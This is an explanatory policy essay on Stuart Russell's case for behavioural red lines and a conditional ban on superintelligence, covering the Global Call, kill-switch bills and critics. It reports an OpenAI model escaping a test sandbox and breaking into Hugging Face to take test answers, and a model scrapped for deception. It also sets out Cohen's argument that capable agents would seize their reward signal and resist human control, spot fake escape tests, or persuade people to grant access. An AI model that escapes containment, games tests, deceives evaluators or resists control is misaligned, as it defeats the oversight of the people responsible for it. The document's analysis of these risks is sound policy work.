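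CHAI played a secondary role in the campaign. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), names CHAI as a co-organizer with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. But the campaign's website describes only CeSIA and The Future Society as managing it. The website lists one person from each as a lead organizer and CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, as an organizer. Russell is a signatory.

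In his supporting statement, Russell said that highly capable AI could be the most significant event in human history and that world powers must "act decisively to ensure it is not the last". He didn't mention red lines in the statement. At the press briefing, he said companies could comply by not building AGI until they knew how to make it safe. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society said at the same briefing that the world would eventually need an independent institution "with teeth" to define and enforce the red lines, The Verge Today reported.

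The obvious criticism of the Call is that it doesn't name a single red line. The organizers reply on the website that they don't endorse specific lines because scientists and diplomats will have to define them together. The OECD explainer divides the work similarly: policymakers, regulators and experts draw the boundary, and developers then have to prove that they stay inside it. The organizers' reply has some merit, because governments must agree on a treaty's wording, and a list from campaigners would have given every government something to reject. But the vagueness makes the signatures weaker evidence of agreement. Somebody who fears mass surveillance and somebody who fears AI systems copying themselves uncontrollably could both sign the text without agreeing on any prohibition.

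The website's examples mix behaviors with capabilities. It lists self-replication as a behavior, but its wording would prohibit the development of AI systems *capable* of replicating or significantly improving themselves without human authorization, which is a capability threshold. Critics have complained that such a ban might cover evolutionary algorithms, an old and harmless kind of program that copies and varies candidate solutions to a problem. The site also cites AI companies' own safety policies as behavioral red lines in operation, but the passage it quotes from OpenAI's policy sets another capability threshold, requiring a halt to development above a certain level of cyberattack ability.

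To answer doubts about whether states would ever agree, the organizers list precedents, including the Biological Weapons Convention of the 1970s. That convention is a weak example because it had no verification measures, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons program after signing. Their better example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. AI would be harder to inspect because a copy of a model is a file and doesn't have to be stored in a guarded warehouse.

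### Trying to write the lines down

In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries tried to be more specific at a closed session in London, part of the Athens Roundtable conference series. They came from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) sorts their ideas into seven areas, including loss of control, weapons, children's safety and the courts. The participants did not fully agree on any red line, but each had notable support.

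They named self-replication as a risk, but the red lines they discussed for loss of control mostly target the conditions that would make it possible. One would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on, and to large financial or cloud computing services. Another would ban models from updating their own weights in real time. A third would ban hidden communication between AI systems.

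An inspector can more easily check whether a model has the password to a cloud account than prove what the model would do with it. But companies now pay for agents because the agents can set up servers by themselves. The participants also doubted that denying access would be enough, because a capable model could get it anyway by exploiting a flaw in its surroundings or persuading a person to help.

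For chemical and biological weapons, several participants wanted to avoid new treaties and instead ask international courts to apply the existing conventions to AI. The chemical weapons inspectorate has begun some of this work, and in March 2026 it reported on possible misuses of AI in its field. Applying existing conventions seems more promising than drafting new ones, since states have already accepted the underlying prohibition, but it doesn't settle how much help a chatbot may give.

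The participants also discussed a system in which governments set the acceptable level of risk and license independent certifiers to check AI models against it. A developer that failed could lose its license to operate. This is the closest the session came to Russell's rule that a company without proof stays off the market.

But they broadly agreed that an ambitious treaty was not the way to start. They expected governments competing over AI to avoid binding international constraints, and preferred model laws, procurement rules and closer coordination between existing regulators. One of the Call's lead organizations ran the event, less than three months after the Call had asked governments for an enforceable agreement.

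Russell continued to make the argument in 2026 through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, where Nitzberg is interim executive director. The campaign held workshops at six events, including the association's conference at UNESCO in Paris. Russell also spoke for the association in New Delhi on 20 February, during the India AI Impact Summit. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records the session. The organizers report that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" at every workshop, but that word overstates the case because the same campaign convened them all. It is also much easier to agree that cyberattacks are a problem than to agree on the wording of a ban.

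### The end-of-2026 deadline

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, an international agreement with enforcement looks out of reach. The organizers had planned for states to endorse initial red lines at the India summit in February, and for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to summarize a fuller set in July. Their own progress report, written around the middle of the year, mentions workshops and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but no red lines that governments adopted in Delhi.

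The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The EU's representative described it as the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members, in the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The General Assembly set it up to discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Its mandate doesn't include negotiating prohibitions. In the consultations beforehand, only governments put capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure) first. Most other groups put safety first. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States took part only at working level, with a White House adviser who emphasized adoption and economic growth.

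Chinese leaders talk more readily about safety. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong quotes President Xi Jinping telling a Shanghai conference on 17 July that AI should drive "shared prosperity and common security". Xi's phrase doesn't commit China to any particular red line. The firmest agreement between China and the United States came in 2024, when their leaders accepted that humans, and never AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. That is a usage red line rather than a behavioral one. Xi and President Trump discussed the need for AI guardrails at their 2026 summit.

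From the start, the organizers' plan for the end of the year was more modest than the text of the Call. They hoped for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a statement by willing ministers launching them. Either would be a start, but the prohibitions would still have to be written.

### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act has the clearest prohibitions, and they mostly apply to uses of AI, such as subliminal manipulation, public social scoring and some kinds of real-time biometric identification. None of these bans would apply if a permitted AI system copied itself to another company's server.

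China has a rule closer in structure to Russell's proposal. According to the OECD explainer, providers of generative AI there must demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. Russell would be unlikely to choose political censorship as his example, but the rule shows that a government can define unacceptable output and put the burden of proof on the developer. The rule does little to specify how strong the demonstration must be, and Chinese regulators presumably accept much less than a formal proof.

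American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois has a similar law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, but a company whose model breaks into other computers could still pass if the framework doesn't commit the company to preventing this.

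The Hugging Face breach, in which an AI system did one of the two things on Russell's standard list, exposed a gap even in the reporting rules. In *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Bailey (2026) writes that none of the three laws on advanced AI would have required anyone to report the breach to the authorities.

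### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive had acknowledged the breach a day earlier, as DW reported. The bill was probably not written in response, because the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

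The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose computing cost more than $100 million. They would have to be able to cut off users, stop a system from running and shut it down completely. They would also have to report certain incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure, and the company would have to obey while it appealed.

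This would give the government something like the power of termination that Russell wants, but it would not require the proof he wants before release. It would also work only on copies a company controls. If a model had already moved itself to a rented server, its developer's switch would not shut down that copy.

The bill's penalties also differ from Russell's. Under the bill, a company could pay up to $2 million a day for failing to meet the requirements and up to $20 million a day for defying an order, but nothing for the incident itself. Russell's proposed fine of 10% of revenue would apply as soon as a system crossed a line. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that fine would be $5 billion, equal to the bill's maximum fine for defying an order for 250 days.

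It isn't clear that the bill would have covered the July breach. It excludes incidents within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI models were taking a test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the models had left. It would then have to show that the breach was a kind of incident the bill covers. One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Another is a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. OpenAI intended the models to solve the test, though not by stealing the answers from another company. Under a behavioral red line, the government would only have to show that the models broke in.

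Another bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to Russell's demand for evidence before release. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The government would then know more about each model, but a test result is much weaker than the proof Russell wants.

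None of this was close to becoming law in the autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported on 15 September that the Republican senator John Kennedy was about to bring a shutdown measure to the Senate. Neither it nor the other AI bills before Congress had a timetable for a vote. Senators from both parties expected no progress, even though the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for the industry to slow down. Two months after the Hugging Face breach, the Democratic senator Mark Warner explained that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

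## Does Russell want superintelligence banned?

Russell wants governments to forbid the development of superintelligence until someone can show that it would be safe. He has signed a call for such a prohibition, but he rejects the word "ban" for it and does not want it to be permanent. Given how he describes the state of research, however, it would not end soon.

In 2019 Russell thought a ban was futile. According to expanding.mind's online outline of his book *Human Compatible*, economic and strategic incentives make it impossible to halt AI progress. He proposed changing how engineers design the machines instead.

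In March 2023, Russell signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI. On a World Economic Forum podcast that year, he complained that people had misread the letter as a call to ban AI research. He wanted companies to stop developing and releasing more powerful models while regulation caught up. He went further on AGI, saying companies should not build it unless they already knew how to keep control of it. He compared going ahead anyway to giving up on reactor containment and generating nuclear power from open explosions.

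The Superintelligence Statement, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, sets conditions, as Russell's rule for AGI did, rather than a time limit like the pause's. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Russell signed the statement. Whitworth notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk did not.

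### "Not a ban"

Russell said the Statement "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His comment appears in the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), and he told Handelsblatt much the same in January 2026.

Russell's claim that this isn't a ban in "the usual sense" is too mild. A prohibition that lasts until safety is proven is a ban for as long as no proof exists, and Russell thinks the industry isn't even on a path to one. He does have a point, because a moratorium normally ends on a set date, while this one would end only when the proof is found. That gives companies a reason to fund the missing research, which a permanent ban would not.

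The second condition, public approval, fits his description less well because it isn't a safety measure. A company with a flawless safety proof would still have to wait for it. Russell did mention it to Handelsblatt, and he has a reason to want it. He told Whitworth that even a safe superintelligence might leave people without a purpose, and that nobody he asks can describe how life alongside it would work. Voters have as much right as computer scientists to decide whether they want to live that way.

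The institute's poll of Americans suggests that the public is not ready to approve superintelligence. Hardin reports that 64% thought it should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but he seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, including people with no opinion.

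### Agents that nobody can test

Russell had already co-written a proposal to forbid a narrower class of system. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argued that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained on a Center for AI Policy podcast that a long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and favor those it predicts will serve a goal better over a long period. The main example is a reinforcement learning agent, which receives a numerical reward for good results and learns to choose actions that bring more reward.

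Cohen's argument starts with an agent that can form theories about the world at least as well as people can. The agent cannot rule out the theory that it would get high reward by interfering with the reward signal, without doing the work people meant to reward. If trying this has little downside, a rational agent will try it. Once it controls the signal, the remaining danger is that somebody will take that control away. The agent can never reduce this danger to zero, so it always has a reason to spend more energy on reducing it, to people's detriment.

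Testing is unlikely to reveal this in advance, because a real opportunity to escape is too dangerous to offer and a capable agent may recognize a fake one. Cohen points out that researchers could spend years showing that fake opportunities expose every existing agent and still learn nothing about the first agent that recognizes one as fake.

Under a behavioral red line, a developer may build the system but must then provide evidence about its conduct. The *Science* proposal would stop the developer before the system is built, because it assumes that nobody can yet provide such evidence for these agents. Whether the prohibition covers an agent depends on how the agent works as well as how capable it is. Cohen has designed an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and pursues only reward received before the door opens. However intelligent it was, this agent would have no incentive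 to affect anything outside the room, so the prohibition would presumably not cover it.

| | Behavioral red lines | *Science* proposal | Superintelligence Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A specified act, such as copying without permission | Building a long-term planning agent above some level of ability | Developing superintelligence |
| Who must show what | The developer, that its system will never commit the act | Researchers, that such agents can be safe | Scientists must broadly agree that development will be safe, and the public must support it |
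| What lifts it | Nothing, though each system can qualify for release | A reliable way to verify safety | Meeting both conditions |

Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that governments should relax the rule in the *Science* proposal once researchers know how to make such agents safely. The proposal is easy to mistake for a permanent ban, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says it holds that these agents should never be developed.

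He also said then that chatbots were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose abilities came from imitating human text. That has changed with the newer reasoning models, which Gardels describes as relentless in pursuing an objective because their developers train them with rewards for verified results. Some commercial models may therefore be close to the class that Russell and his co-authors wanted to forbid. How close they are depends on the ability threshold a regulator sets, and Cohen offers only "proxies" for measuring ability.

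### Are red lines a ban in disguise?

If no developer can prove that a large language model will never cross a red line, requiring that proof amounts to banning the model. Russell replied at the Global Call's press briefing that companies can comply by holding off on AGI. This accepts most of the objection, because a company that complies by not building AGI is in effect banned from building it.

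His reply also doesn't address existing products. The Statement would not remove any current chatbot from the market. Red lines would apply to all general-purpose systems, so if regulators insisted on formal proof, they would have to withdraw the models that people use now. Red lines would then be far more disruptive than the Statement's prohibition, even though they sound more modest. If regulators accepted safety cases instead, many models could probably stay, so whether red lines amount to a ban depends largely on the standard of proof.

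Russell described a precedent on the World Economic Forum podcast in 2023. China had announced rules requiring AI systems to output true information. Language models cannot do this reliably, so some people interpreted the rules as a ban on them, but Chinese companies have kept releasing language models. A government may quietly accept less than a rule demands when nobody can meet it. This seems a more likely failure for red lines than an accidental ban.

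Russell's other defense is that people can have most of the benefits without AGI. He gave Handelsblatt the example of the protein-folding models behind a 2024 Nobel Prize, which are specialized tools. This is a good argument for waiting on AGI but a weaker one for withdrawing today's general-purpose models, because a specialized tool can't replace everything they do.

### Obeying every line

The opposite objection is that a system could respect every red line and still take control from people. Russell described such a scenario to Handelsblatt, though he was talking about jobs. Shareholders notice that a competitor has replaced its chief executive with an AI system that has read every news feed in the world and manages hundreds of activities at once. They replace theirs too, and other companies follow. No system has copied itself without permission or broken into anything, and the shareholders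 approved each appointment. Yet people have handed over control of much of the economy, and any company that tried to take back control would lose to its rivals.

Russell concedes that the red lines are not sufficient for safety, and a World Economic Forum article he co-wrote calls them a "starting point" that is not meant to be exhaustive. People can list only the behaviors they have thought of, and a superintelligent system would by definition think of more. A ban on building the system doesn't have this weakness, so it is reasonable for Russell to support both the red lines and a ban.

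Even together, the two leave a gap. AI systems could replace chief executives well before they outperformed all humans at essentially everything, so the Statement might not apply in time. Russell told Handelsblatt that it sets conditions for AGI, which would cover this case, but the Statement's text mentions only superintelligence.

### Those who want a firmer prohibition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, is more pessimistic than Russell. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. In response, MIRI staff have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities but keep current, safe applications.

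Their agreement would also last only until development can proceed without the risks, so it resembles in form what Russell signed. The disagreement is about whether that will ever happen. Russell told Whitworth that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI see no way to make a system both superintelligent and safe, and added, "I think it can be done."

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants a global ban on AI that can outsmart and overpower people. Miotti argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. After the Hugging Face breach, Miotti urged governments to act without waiting for another warning in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME in September 2026.

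Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill he announced with Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, according to the Sanders office release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The pause resembles the one in the 2023 letter, but the permanent ban goes beyond anything Russell has signed, because no proof of safety would lift it.

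Legislators cite Russell anyway. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centers, their announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, named him among the people behind the 2023 appeal.

In Britain, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked Andy Burnham to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government answered that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

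### Those who want none

Critics of a ban, including the American policy analyst Dean Ball, argue that it is vague, would concentrate power and would help China.

The charge of vagueness is fair. The Statement's definition covers "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the institute wrote "most" in its own press release. A model that beat everyone at most tasks and failed at the rest would be superintelligent only under the second definition. Under either one, a developer couldn't tell before training whether a model would be superintelligent. The Statement also doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, or who would count them. Red lines are hard to define too, but an investigator can at least look for an unauthorized copy.

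Supporters acknowledge that a prohibition would concentrate power. Somebody would have to police who trains large models and, if the prohibition ended, decide who could build superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement risks authoritarianism and would require the United States to give up its lead in AI.

The Townhall opinion column *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) recommends regulation and better security instead of a ban. Someone with that view could still support behavioral red lines, at least if companies can meet the required standard of proof.

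Russell told Whitworth that American policy rests on a false story that China doesn't regulate AI. He said Chinese developers have to submit their systems to rigorous government testing. That answers the claim that only Western companies face rules, but it doesn't show that China would give up superintelligence, which is a much larger sacrifice than submitting a chatbot for testing.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a bolder answer in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that any state that understood the danger would want a treaty out of fear for its own survival, and point out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. But North Korea did build them, in defiance of international law, and a superintelligence treaty would have to prevent building, not just use.

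### Why the companies don't stop

Russell explains the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for everyone. He told an interviewer, whom Gardels quotes, that a company that held back its next system until it had solved the control problem would go out of business, and that its investors would fire whoever made that decision. In February 2026 he said he believed that the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

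Gardels reports that, according to Russell, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they want to stop, but only if everyone else agrees to. Russell takes such remarks as signals to governments to step in.

These remarks might describe a game other than the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each choose whether to stop or race. If both stop, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, and a company that stops alone gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that races alone gets more than 3, say 4, so each company does better by racing whatever the other does. If a company that races alone gets only 2, a company that trusts its rival to stop will want to stop too.

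In the second case, the companies mainly need a reliable way to check on each other. In the first case, someone also has to penalize racing. A penalty of 2 would be enough, because stopping would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. Which case applies depends partly on how dangerous superintelligence is. If it would certainly kill its builder too, nobody gains by racing alone, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares expect states to cooperate once they understand the danger. Executives who put the risk at 10% or 25% may still be tempted to race.

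There is little evidence about what AI companies would do, since until somebody offers an agreement they can say they would stop without having to do it. They can act alone to some extent, as OpenAI did when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved deceptive in tests. Russell's reaction, in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, was "I think it's about time". But giving up one model is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping until someone solves the control problem.

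A chief executive whom Russell doesn't name told him that governments won't intervene until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considers such a disaster the best case, because the alternative is a larger catastrophe later. In late 2025, Russell hoped for a gentler interruption. He told Whitworth there was a 75% chance that the AI investment bubble would burst, which might give researchers a decade to redirect the technology.

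Russell now cites the same incentives that made a ban look futile in 2019 as a reason for government action. This is consistent for companies within one country, because a government can impose a penalty that changes their choice, but no authority can do that to the United States or China. In The Trajectory's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, Russell suggests that international coordination might begin with principles on which states already agree and leave the harder problems for later.
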